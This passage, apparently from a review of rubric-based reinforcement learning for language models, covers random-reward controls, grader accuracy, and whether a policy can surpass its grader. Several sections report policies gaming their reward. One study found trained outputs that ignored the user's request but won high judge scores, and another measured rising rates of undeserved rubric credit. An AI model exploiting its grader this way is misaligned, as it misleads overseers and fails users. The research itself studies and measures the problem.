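| Supervised training on the responses that score best on the rubric | Reinforcement learning | Picking good examples to imitate is enough |
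| A random reward | All information in the reward | Training would have helped whatever the reward was |

Gunjal and colleagues ran both rubric-free judges. In their HealthBench results, a reference answer alone helped almost as much as a rubric written without one, which lends considerable support to the skeptic's suspicion about reference answers. The other two controls test whether reinforcement learning and an informative reward are necessary.

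### Rewards by coin toss

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested random rewards in mathematics, where they could compare the result with correct rewards. A coin-toss reward has $\rho^+=\rho^-=0.5$, which makes $J$ zero. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 updates, changing only the reward between runs. Accuracy on MATH-500 started at 49.4%.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
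|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss, whatever the response | 21.4 |
| Any answer placed in a box | 13.8 |

A researcher who ran only the last of these, for example, could easily have announced a new training method. But the gains depended heavily on the model. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed the same or got worse with the spurious rewards. Even for Qwen, the effect was much smaller on the 2025 AIME, whose questions postdate the model's training data. Rewards based on anything other than the correct answer changed accuracy on that test by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage.

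Shao and colleagues trace part of the effect to a behavior that Qwen2.5-Math learned in pretraining. About 65% of its answers included Python code, which it could not run. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. After training on spurious rewards, the share with code exceeded 90%. Lambert, a co-author, describes much of the training's effect on these models as "helping the model to simply use its code reasoning more" in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*. More frequent use of code can't explain the whole effect, because if each kind of answer had kept its original accuracy, a model that wrote code every time would have reached only 60.9%. That is a gain of 11.5 points, about half the gain from the coin toss.

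The 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* adds a mechanism by which random rewards could strengthen a model's existing habits. GRPO's clipping stops rewarding increases in a token's probability once it has risen by a set proportion, such as 20%. A token with a probability of 0.1 reaches that limit at 0.12, but one with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching it. Clipping therefore limits random increases for unlikely tokens but not for likely ones, so the model drifts towards what it already tended to do.

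Later work disputes this. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that random rewards mainly change the model's entropy, or how widely it spreads its choices. According to Gupta and Joshi, the study concludes that the clipping bias is too small to carry a learning signal. Other researchers suspect that the benchmark leaked into the pretraining data. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object to the baselines. They argue that if reinforcement learning is supposed to improve reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model with a better prompt, which requires no further training.

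Leakage can't explain everything either. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems and versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in pretraining. The early versions barely improved even with correct rewards. Versions from late in pretraining improved with correct rewards but hardly at all with random ones. Once the model had begun a further stage of training on curated, task-focused text, some runs with random rewards made large gains. Mao and colleagues also took one version from before that stage began and one from after, and trained both on identical responses with identical random rewards. When the responses came from the later version, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. The largest gains, however, are from the best of many runs. One run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the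 average gain across the 16 runs in its group was only 4.5 points.

This is a particular concern for rubric research because Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 training studies they reviewed used a Qwen model. Most of the medical and scientific policies described earlier are Qwen models too. When a study compares its policy only with the starting model, some of the gain might have appeared under any reward. Comparing two trained policies is safer, since such an effect should help both. Gunjal and colleagues' advantage over the direct rating on GPQA-Diamond is therefore less open to this doubt than a gain measured from the starting model. Gupta and Joshi recommend that every study include random-reward and format-reward runs, but rubric studies don't seem to have done so yet.

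The closest substitute for a test with random rewards is an experiment with RuscaRL, a method that shows the policy parts of the rubric early in training. Gupta and Joshi report that negating the rubrics lowered scores from 23.4 to 2.9, while incomplete rubrics lowered them gradually. In mathematics, rewarding wrong answers had raised Qwen's accuracy by 24 points, so rubric training is evidently more sensitive to what is rewarded. Random rewards would still be a more informative test, because a policy can easily learn to do the opposite of what a rubric asks.

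*RubricArmor* (2026) compares several methods of writing rubrics for the same 2,000 user queries and trains policies on each. With the best rubrics, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose by a relative 56% over the untrained model and was 6.6% above the strongest competing method. The 6.6% gain is the better estimate of what the improved rubrics contributed, because both policies in that comparison were trained with reinforcement learning.

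### Imitating the answers a rubric selects

A rubric can also improve a model without reinforcement learning. A grader scores several answers to each prompt, and the model learns to imitate the best one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) includes this control for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The supervised runs used about 26,000 answers released with the RubricHub collection, each the best of six by rubric score. The reinforcement learning runs used the weighted sum as their reward for 300 updates, with Doubao-mini as the grader. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the open-ended answers. The table shows the change from the untrained model, averaged over three training runs.

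| Benchmark | 4B, supervised | 4B, rubric reward | 8B, supervised | 8B, rubric reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench (varied writing tasks) | +14.7 | +15.3 | +14.3 | +14.2 |
| Creative-v3 (creative writing) | +7.6 | +7.2 | +7.8 | +2.8 |
| Arena-Hard (dialogue) | +8.7 | +4.4 | +11.5 | +5.7 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | +9.1 | +5.8 | +9.0 | +5.0 |
| ResearchQA (research questions) | +11.4 | +11.1 | +11.5 | +9.9 |
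| MedQA (medical exams, answer key) | −5.7 | −2.6 | −1.2 | −0.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, answer key) | −5.1 | +3.6 | −12.0 | +6.9 |
| Average of all seven | +5.8 | +6.4 | +5.8 | +6.3 |

Rubric rewards and supervised training produce similar average scores, with 45.6 and 45.0 at 4B and 50.4 and 49.9 at 8B, but the results differ by answer format. Supervised training scores higher on the five benchmarks with open-ended answers, by an average of 1.5 points at 4B and 3.3 points at 8B. Rubric rewards score higher on the two multiple-choice tests, by an average of 5.9 points at 4B and 10.0 points at 8B.

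Rubric rewards are meant for work that has no answer key, but in this comparison reinforcement learning outperforms supervised training only on tests that have one. On open-ended work, supervised training on answers selected by the rubric does at least as well. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning trains the policy on its own responses and so disrupts less of what it had already learned, while supervised training pushes it towards text it would not have generated.

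The GPQA-Diamond result needs some caution because one of the three rubric-trained policies at 4B scored 39.4, below the untrained model's 41.1. The other two scored 46.8 and 48.0. The fall on MedQA at that size is more consistent, since all three runs ended between 61.2 and 63.5, below the starting score of 65.2. The comparison with supervised training also isn't perfectly matched, because each supervised model had to cover all the domains, while reinforcement learning produced a specialist for each. That should favour the rubric rewards. On the other hand, if a stronger model wrote the candidate answers, the supervised runs could copy them directly.

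Supervised training did less well in the experiments by Gunjal and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues, and the choice of answers to imitate probably explains much of the difference. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows that supervised training on well-chosen answers is a strong baseline. On physician-written criteria held out from training, its supervised models scored above the untrained model, while its rubric-trained models scored far below it.

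### Judges with and without a rubric

Defenders of rubrics respond to the charge that the reward inherits the judge's errors by arguing that a rubric reduces them. Gunjal and colleagues tested this on pairs of answers to about 3,000 HealthBench prompts. A practitioner had approved one answer in each pair, and the other was a version the researchers had deliberately altered. Judges of every size preferred the approved answer more often when they had a rubric. The smallest judges improved most, and rubrics written from reference answers helped more than those written without them.

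Better judging also led to better policies. Across judges of different sizes, the trained policies scored between 25.0 and 27.9 with a rubric and between 22.0 and 25.4 without one. The largest gain, 4.7 points, came with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, which had been the weakest without a rubric. A developer who can't afford a large grader therefore has a reason to use rubrics. But recognizing an altered answer is a fairly easy test for a judge. In training, updates push the policy toward whatever the judge overrates.

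Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested LLM judges by using them to train policies. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality and had it score about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. They then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce those scores, and used these smaller judges to train policies for up to 1,200 updates. GPT-OSS-120B also scored the finished policies, so the researchers could tell when a policy scored well with its own judge but not with GPT-OSS-120B.

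The judges that scored without reasoning first failed at every size. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score from their judge while GPT-OSS-120B rated them lower and lower. A larger judge delayed the decline and raised the peak before it, but did not prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the original model did not prevent it either.

Liu and colleagues then gave the 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric written by GPT-OSS-120B for each prompt, both during the judge's own training and while it was training policies. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with GPT-OSS-120B, the rubrics raised an untrained judge's score from 41.7 to 60.9, which fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that weak judges benefit most. The trained judge's score rose only from 87.8 to 89.7, and the policies still learned to exploit it.

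Judges that reasoned before scoring seemed to solve the problem. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached an agreement of 89.3, slightly below that of the larger judge with rubrics, but policies trained on it kept improving by GPT-OSS-120B's scores. The two judges had nearly identical agreement scores on a fixed set of answers, but training on them had opposite outcomes, so the accuracy figures researchers usually quote for a grader are weak evidence of how reliable it will be as a reward.

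Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 outputs from one of these apparently successful policies, Llama-3.1-8B trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, and found that the improvement was false. None of the outputs did what the user asked. They instead contained material that led the judge to give a high score. GPT-OSS-120B shared the training judge's weakness, and rewriting GPT-OSS-120B's instructions to target the pattern did not remove it.

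The same outputs also earned inflated scores from a judge not used in training. On the creative writing portion of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compared each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the small policy model scored 89.6%, just above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and well above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%). It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but a Llama policy trained with a pairwise judge used a similar strategy to reach 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. The Qwen policies did not reach the same level, so not every model learns the strategy.

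The study counts most against the rubric method that did best for Gunjal and colleagues, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating. It did not test separate verdicts on each criterion. A judge giving those may be harder to mislead, since an answer that contains no dose plainly fails a criterion that asks for one. But yes-or-no verdicts can also fail. Gupta and Joshi describe training against a yes-or-no judge of mathematical answers, in which 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs. Liu and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Gunjal and colleagues, because Liu and colleagues trained up to four times as long and their policies often improved before they declined.

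### How far the objection holds

People can also inspect separate verdicts. In the bicarbonate example, a judge might rate both the answer with the right dose and the one with the wrong dose 6 out of 10, which would give a physician nothing definite to correct. The rubric's verdicts show which answer failed the dose criterion, and the physician can check that verdict or raise the criterion's weight. Researchers could measure the weak grader's 10.3% rate of undeserved credit only because the grader had judged the criteria one at a time.

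This benefit is harder to combine with the best training results than defenders tend to acknowledge. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results with a single rating, which produces no separate verdicts to inspect. A developer could use the rating as the reward and collect verdicts as an audit, but the verdicts wouldn't fully explain the reward. Inspecting verdicts also can't reveal a criterion missing from the rubric. As Gupta and Joshi put it, "a better verifier does not fix a misspecified rubric".

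Still, a rubric does more than restate the judge's opinion. Gunjal and colleagues used the same judge throughout, and even rubrics that a small model wrote without reference answers beat the judge's direct ratings, so a stronger rubric writer can't fully explain the gain. Some of the difference may arise because the evaluation also relied on rubrics, but the criteria clearly changed what the policy learned.

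The skeptic's objection is stronger for long training. Liu and colleagues gave a judge rubrics from the same model whose approval the policies were supposed to win, and the policies still learned to exploit the judge. The objection is also strong against crediting reinforcement learning itself with the gains on open-ended work, since supervised training on rubric-selected answers did as well or better there. That control takes little compute, because the grader scores each answer only once, before training starts. A paper that claims to have carried the gains of verifiable rewards into advice or writing should include this control, with at least one policy that isn't a Qwen model.

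## Testing whether a model can become better than its grader

Supervised training on rubric-selected answers did about as well as reinforcement learning on open-ended work, but it does little to push a policy beyond the answers it imitates. Under reinforcement learning, the policy keeps writing new responses for the grader to choose among, so in principle it can go further. Whether it can become better than its grader depends on what "better" means. The policy might write better responses than the grader would to the same prompts, write responses whose merits the grader cannot recognize even with the rubric, or surpass the rubric's author, who is often a physician or a stronger model.

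It is easy to achieve one of these without the others. In the bicarbonate example, a small grader can check the dose without being able to work it out, because the rubric states that 150 mEq is correct. A policy could learn correct doses that the grader would have got wrong on its own. It would then be a better writer than the grader, but it would have learned only what the rubric's author already knew.

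### Picking good drafts and writing them

The usual reason to expect a policy to outwrite its grader is the generation-verification gap. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues define the gap by letting a model choose among its own drafts. Let $Q(x,y)$ be the quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model draws $N$ responses and ranks one of them, $y_{i^*}$, highest. The gap is

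$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(x,y_{i^*})\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[Q(x,y)\big]$$

where the second term is the expected quality of a single draw. To check that the gap exists in fiction, the researchers had Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters pick the best of their own stories, and used GPT-5.2's preferences as the measure of quality. The chosen stories were better than single draws even when the model had only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of drafts, and it was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model.

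Suppose two drafts score 60 and 70 out of 100, and a grader picks the better one with probability $p$. A random pick is worth 65 on average and the grader's pick is worth $60+10p$, so the grader adds

$$10p-5=(2p-1)\times 5$$

points. That is +2 at $p=0.7$, nothing at $p=0.5$ and −1 at $p=0.4$. The formula does not depend on how well the grader writes. A grader whose own drafts never score above 50 still adds 2 points if it picks correctly 70% of the time.

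With many pairs of drafts, it also matters which pairs the grader gets wrong. For $N=2$, Motwani and colleagues split the gap into two factors:

$$\text{Gap}=\mu\,\nu,\qquad \mu=\mathbb{E}|\Delta|,\qquad \nu=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[|\Delta|\,(q-\tfrac12)\big]}{\mathbb{E}|\Delta|}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in quality between two drafts and $q$ is the probability that the grader ranks the better one higher. The first factor, $\mu$, measures how much the drafts vary in quality. The second, $\nu$, measures the grader's skill, with more weight on pairs that differ more. If a grader correctly ranks nine pairs that differ by 1 point each but misranks a tenth that differs by 20 points, it is 90% accurate, yet following its rankings is 0.55 points per pair worse than choosing at random. A medical grader that notices small omissions but misses an occasional dangerous dose could easily have this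 problem.

A small, idealized training update rewarded by pairwise wins raises expected quality by about $\beta/2$ times the gap, where $\beta$ sets the size of the update. This guarantee covers only one step. Each later step needs a positive gap on the responses the policy is producing by then, so a grader's accuracy on the starting model's responses is informative only about the start of training. The gap can later close because the policy's responses all become equally good, or because the grader can no longer distinguish better ones from worse ones. It becomes negative if the policy finds responses that the grader overrates.

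The grader's accuracy on the policy's current outputs limits training. While that accuracy stays above chance, the policy can keep improving, possibly long after it writes better than the grader. Training may also improve qualities that the grader cannot recognize, if they correlate with ones it can. For example, if stories with clear plots also tend to have better dialogue, training with a grader that can judge only plot will improve both for a while.

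### A model trained by its own frozen copy

*Rubric Curriculum RL* tests this in fiction with Qwen3-4B as the policy and a frozen copy of the same model as the grader. No stronger model takes part in the training, which uses only 200 story prompts. For each prompt the policy writes eight stories, and the grader compares them in pairs on one criterion at a time. The reward for story $i$ on criterion $m$ is the share of the other stories it beats:

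$$R^{(m)}_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} y^{(m)}_{i\succ j}$$

where $G=8$ and $y^{(m)}_{i\succ j}$ is 1 if the grader prefers story $i$ to story $j$. The 13 criteria are the same for every prompt. The first is whether the story addresses the prompt, and training adds another every 100 updates, ending with originality. The newest criterion carries half the weight and the earlier ones share the other half equally, so with four active criteria the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6. This takes a lot of grading. By the end, comparing every pair once on every criterion takes 364 comparisons per prompt.

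The researchers chose the pace for adding criteria based on a separate experiment, in which they trained each model on a single criterion. Performance on that criterion kept rising, but overall story quality peaked at about update 100 and then declined. They add a new criterion at that point, hoping to gain the benefit of each one before the policy starts to exploit it.

Motwani and colleagues give two arguments for comparing pairs. The first is that the average win rate in a group is always one half, so the policy can't raise the average reward by adding something the grader likes to every story. GRPO already cancels credit that all the responses share, which reduces this advantage. Comparisons are probably more useful for separating two stories that would get the same absolute score. The second argument is for comparing on one criterion at a time. In a simple statistical model, an overall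 comparison based on $K$ equally weighted criteria carries roughly $1/K^2$ as much information about any one of them as a comparison on that criterion alone, or 1/169 for 13 criteria.

Three professional annotators then judged 500 pairs of stories, each with one story from the trained policy and one from the base model, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained policy's story 70.5% of the time, and all three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. The preference held for every quality they rated, from coherence (61.5%) to creativity (66.5%), and they did not significantly favour longer stories.

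On FictionBench, a set of story prompts with GPT-5.2 as the judge, training raised the policy's win rate from 1.8% to 27.9% against Qwen3-14B and from 12.1% to 40.0% against Qwen3-8B. Both models are larger than the policy, which still lost to both more often than it won.

The method also worked better on larger models. After training, a 0.6-billion-parameter model beat its own starting version 54.6% of the time, compared with 75.2% for a 14-billion-parameter model. This fits the finding that larger models have a larger gap, since a very small model can hardly tell which of its stories is better. Llama-3.2-3B reached 76.4%, so the improvement is not limited to Qwen models.

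The ablations separate the effect of comparing pairs from the effect of adding criteria gradually. The win rates are against the base model, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. Creative Writing v3 is another set of story prompts.

| Scoring | Criteria | FictionBench win rate | Creative Writing v3 win rate | HealthBench gain | HealthBench Consensus gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | All at once | 57.5% | 61.1% | 8.3% | 7.5% |
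| Absolute | Added gradually | 55.7% | 61.4% | 13.4% | 23.9% |
| Pairwise | All at once | 69.6% | 68.2% | – | – |
| Pairwise | Added gradually | 73.9% | 69.3% | 14.6% | 25.4% |

Most of the improvement in fiction comes from comparing pairs, while in medical advice most of it comes from adding the criteria gradually, and pairwise scoring contributes little. Motwani and colleagues suggest that this is because a grader can reliably judge many medical criteria, such as whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, without a second response to compare. Training on their 13 general medical criteria also worked better than training on HealthBench's own rubrics for each conversation, which produced gains of 13.5% on the full set and 10.5% on Consensus. This is surprising because Gunjal and colleagues found that a generic list did worse than specific rubrics, though that list had only four items.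 Motwani and colleagues drew partly on HealthBench's rubrics to write the 13 criteria, so the test was not independent of the training.

Small differences in the table mean little. Three random orders of the criteria gave win rates of 73.9% to 81.0% on FictionBench, at least as good as the designed order, but the same three policies ranged from 51.4% to 72.1% on Creative Writing v3. The evaluators also disagreed about how much the policy had improved. Claude 4.5 Opus preferred the trained policy's stories in 59.2% of direct comparisons but gave them a slightly lower average score than the base model's, 40.0 against 40.8. Adding a penalty for drifting from the starting model reduced the FictionBench win rate to 50.5%, so the method only works if the policy can move far from that model.

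This is good evidence that a policy can write better than its grader. The grader and the base model are the same model, so annotators who preferred the policy's stories to the base model's also preferred them to the grader's own writing. The result doesn't show that the policy developed merits the grader couldn't recognize, because a policy that had only learned to write on its first attempt the kind of story it would previously have picked from many drafts could produce the same result. A test for unrecognized merits would have annotators rank pairs of the trained policy's own stories, then check whether the policy kept improving after the frozen grader matched those rankings no more often than chance. The study also doesn't show that the policy writes better than the researchers who wrote the rubric, since nobody compared its stories with theirs.

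### When the policy learns the grader's mistakes

A preference for the trained policy also does not show how much of the grader's approval the policy deserved. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this one criterion at a time in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts, with rubrics from RubricHub. In each field they trained once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all other settings the same.

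A panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the same responses as the grader, but its scores were never used in the reward. The panel and the grader used the same rubrics, so any difference between their scores comes from how they applied the criteria.

Every 25 updates, the researchers looked at the criteria that had newly gained credit from the grader since the last check. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these that the whole panel rejected:

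$$\text{ExploitationRate}(t)=\frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N^{(t)}_{i,k}\,J^{(t)}_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N^{(t)}_{i,k}}$$

The weight of criterion $k$ for prompt $i$ is $w_{i,k}$. $N^{(t)}_{i,k}$ is 1 if the grader credits the criterion at check $t$ but did not credit it at the previous check. $J^{(t)}_{i,k}$ is 1 if all three panel members say the response does not meet the criterion. If ten equally weighted criteria gain credit and the panel unanimously rejects four, the rate is 40%.

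| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine: agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Medicine: exploitation rate | rises from 39% to 65% | stays at 15–21% |
| Science: agreement with the panel before training | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Science: exploitation rate | rises from 63% to 75% | stays at 19–28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, nearly two-thirds of the new credit was for criteria that every panel member said the response had failed. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, did no better with the same grader, as their share of such credit also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

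The exploitation rate's level is harder to interpret than its trend. Responses vary from one check to the next, so some criteria gain credit by chance, and a lenient grader would give some undeserved credit even if the policy had learned nothing. But counting only unanimous rejections misses cases where the panel was split. The rise in the rate is better evidence of exploitation, as is the fact that the weak grader's scores kept climbing while the panel's levelled off. Scores on HealthBench, which GPT-4.1 graded, followed the panel's. With the weak grader, the policy peaked at 29.3 after 200 updates and fell to 27.7 by update 450, losing a quarter of its gain. With the strong grader, it reached 31.9 at update 350 and stayed near there.

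Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the graders and the panel with human experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which weights passes and failures equally. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, the strong grader about 80, and the weak grader 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The two graders differed by only 4 to 6 points, yet the policy trained with the strong grader kept improving while the one trained with the weak grader got worse. The strong grader agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did, so some of the 15–21% of credits that the panel rejected may have been correct.

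To find out what was going wrong, the researchers had GPT-5.4 describe the cause of each undeserved credit, then sorted the 53,447 cases into three kinds:

- In 36.0%, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. An answer might recommend 150 mEq of bicarbonate but not explain why, and still get credit for a criterion that asks for both.
- In 34.6%, the grader treated something implied or missing as if the response had stated it. It might credit an answer with a warning about overcorrection merely because the recommended dose was cautious.
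- In 29.4%, the grader matched the criterion too loosely, for instance by accepting a general remark about the risks of bicarbonate where the criterion named a specific one.

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. This suggests some fairly simple remedies. The grading instructions already told the grader to refuse credit if any part of a criterion was missing, so splitting compound criteria into single statements may work better than repeating the instruction. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), which deals with AI agents, requires the grader to quote the offending action word for word whenever it reports a violation. A similar rule for giving credit could help with implied content, since it would make it harder for the grader to credit a sentence that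 isn't there.

A grader can also be much worse at judging one quality than another. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) chose their training grader by testing five candidates against three frontier models. The best candidate, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had a correlation of 0.714 with the frontier models. All five were better at judging whether a statement was correct than whether the response needed it. A policy trained on such verdicts could probably learn to avoid errors long before it learned to leave out unnecessary statements. Better grading would not fix every problem. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model even to policies trained with the strong grader, and Ryu and colleagues found the same with their newer grader.

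These results are hard to reconcile with *Rubric Curriculum RL*, where the policy improved over 1,300 updates with a 4-billion-parameter grader that is unlikely to be more accurate than GPT-4o-mini. The most likely explanation is that the smaller grader had an easier task. It only had to judge which of two stories was better on one general quality, while GPT-4o-mini had to decide whether a response contained specific medical facts. The changing criteria may also have given the policy less time to exploit any one weakness in the grader. But the two studies measured different things, and the frozen grader may well have made many mistakes that a panel would have caught. A policy can win 70% of comparisons with the base model even if much of its later reward was undeserved.

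### Graders that change during training

If a frozen grader becomes less accurate on the policy's new responses, a natural remedy is to train the grader too. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an early version of this in a very large model. Kimi K2 acts as its own critic. It ranks its responses to open-ended prompts by comparing them in pairs against several sets of rubrics, which cover general values, known forms of reward hacking, and instructions for particular tasks. Throughout training, the team also updates the critic on the model's responses to prompts with verifiable rewards. They hope that learning to judge mathematics and code correctly will also make the critic a better judge of writing.

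If that worked, it would very directly carry the gains of verifiable rewards into other domains. The report credits the approach with broad improvements, including in creative writing, but its account of the method has no figures that isolate the effect of updating the critic. The abstract of *Kimi K2.5* (2026), which describes the model's successor, focuses on training with images and on teams of parallel agents, and does not mention the critic.

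Some evidence supports the first half of the idea, that a model can learn to criticize from verifiable tasks. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) trains a model both to answer questions and to criticize answers. A critique is hard to check directly, so the model uses it to revise the answer several times, and the critique's reward depends on how many revisions are correct. This less noisy reward improved both the answers and the critiques. But these tasks have known answers, so the result doesn't show that the skill extends to judging fiction or advice.

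In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) compare a fixed grader with one that changes during training, a comparison missing from Kimi K2's description. They trained Qwen3-32B on the 4,000 HealthBench conversations outside the Hard subset, using physicians' rubrics. In one run, a frozen copy of the model graded the responses. In two others, the model being trained graded its own responses, so the grader changed with every update. GPT-4.1 then scored the trained models on HealthBench Hard.

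| Policy | HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 14.7 |
| Trained with a frozen grader | 44.6 |
| Trained with itself as grader | 48.6 |
| Trained with itself as grader, more random sampling of verdicts | 50.0 |
| GPT-5, for comparison | 46.2 |

Here too, the policy wrote much better responses than its grader, at least by GPT-4.1's judgment. With self-grading, the grader's agreement with physicians held up during training. Even in the run with a frozen grader, the trained model graded slightly better than before, with macro-F1 rising from 67.0 to 67.5. Self-grading also cut the time per update by 25–35% with half as many processors.

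It is less clear that better grading caused the extra 4 to 5 points. Sampling verdicts more randomly did not measurably change the original model's grading accuracy, yet the two self-graded runs differ by 1.4 points, so some of the advantage may be chance. The self-graded policy also reached the maximum response length sooner, and as in other HealthBench experiments, its answers became more complete but less concise and readable. Self-grading also risks leniency. Before training, Qwen3-32B gave its own answers 28.8 on HealthBench Hard, almost twice the score GPT-4.1 gave them. The training and test rubrics came from the same benchmark, and Mahmoud and colleagues cite work on research plans as a warning that self-graded gains may not transfer to stronger evaluators.

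Ye and colleagues also tried to improve the grader deliberately, using 1,000 examples of GPT-4.1's verdicts. Training on these alone raised macro-F1 from 62.7 to 65.1 for Qwen3-8B and from 67.0 to 68.4 for Qwen3-32B. When they mixed the examples into ordinary rubric training, the smaller model's score on HealthBench Hard rose from 35.4 to 38.0, with Qwen3-32B as the evaluator, but the larger model's score fell. A measurable improvement in grading therefore does not guarantee a better policy. Ye and colleagues suspect that the larger model was already a good enough grader and that the added grading task interfered with the original training.

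Sampling a grader several times and taking the majority vote is a way to make it more accurate with less compute. In *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026), a frozen critic predicts whether a proposed idea will improve a machine-learning program, and the policy earns a reward if most of the critic's votes are yes. Training on these votes alone, without running the programs, gave the policy a useful signal. More votes helped on two of the tasks, and the researchers chose 16 to balance this gain against the extra compute.

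Voting helps only when a grader is right more than half the time. Suppose a grader picks the better of the two drafts in the earlier example with probability 0.6 and its votes are independent. A majority of five votes is right 68% of the time, and the gain rises from 1 point to 1.8. At a probability of 0.4, the majority is right 32% of the time, and the loss grows from 1 point to 1.8. Extra votes therefore make the reward worse once a policy has learned to exploit its grader.

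In non-verifiable domains, a critic that learns during training needs its own reward. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) compares three. The first scores the critique itself, for example on whether it is specific and faithful to the text. The second ignores the critique and scores whether the revised response is better than the original. The third scores everything together, based on whether the critique found a real weakness and the revision fixed it. Advice that merely sounds good is less likely to earn a reward based on improvement in the response. But another language model judges that improvement, so training still depends on how well that model can recognize better writing.

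Researchers have the least evidence that a model can surpass the author of its rubric, partly because that author is usually a stronger model or a human expert. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) removes that advantage by having the policy write the rubrics for its own reasoning. With these rubrics as the only reward, the policy's accuracy on reasoning tasks improved steadily. The study also includes a random-reward control, which most rubric research lacks. When random scores replaced the rubric scores, accuracy did not improve, and it dropped suddenly after about 200 updates. So a model can surpass the version of itself that wrote its first rubrics, at least where an answer key can confirm the improvement. To show the same for medical advice, researchers would need experts to compare the policy's answers with answers written by the rubric's author.

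## Measuring qualities that no criterion covers

Better grading doesn't help with qualities that the rubric leaves out. To find out whether training improves or harms them, researchers can reward a policy for some qualities and then measure others that the training did not reward.

Training on a rubric could improve or worsen the qualities it doesn't cover. Meeting the criteria may take a skill that also improves those qualities. For example, a policy that has to read medical questions closely to get the dose right may also get better at identifying what worries the patient. But a reader's attention is limited. If an extra fact raises the reward and burying the main advice doesn't lower it, training will favour adding the fact.

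A test can reveal more when its measure differs more from the one used in training. Testing on new prompts with the same kind of criteria mostly checks whether the policy has memorized its training prompts. Criteria that other people wrote about other qualities reveal more. Judges who see no rubric can consider any quality, but their own preferences affect their judgments.

### Judges who see no rubric

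Mahmoud and colleagues ran this test on the medical policy they had trained with their strong grader. Their panel of three frontier models compared the policy's answers to 500 prompts with those of the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When given the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Since the same models judged the same answers both times, the reversal must come from a change in the criteria they applied.

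Without a rubric, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics encouraged this. They had a language model classify all 12,956 criteria for these prompts. Presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for containing something such as a particular fact, at least three symptoms or advice to see a doctor, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which require an answer to be free of something such as medical errors or invented details, carried only 8.6%. It is much harder to list every way an answer could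 mislead or ramble than to list what a good one should contain.

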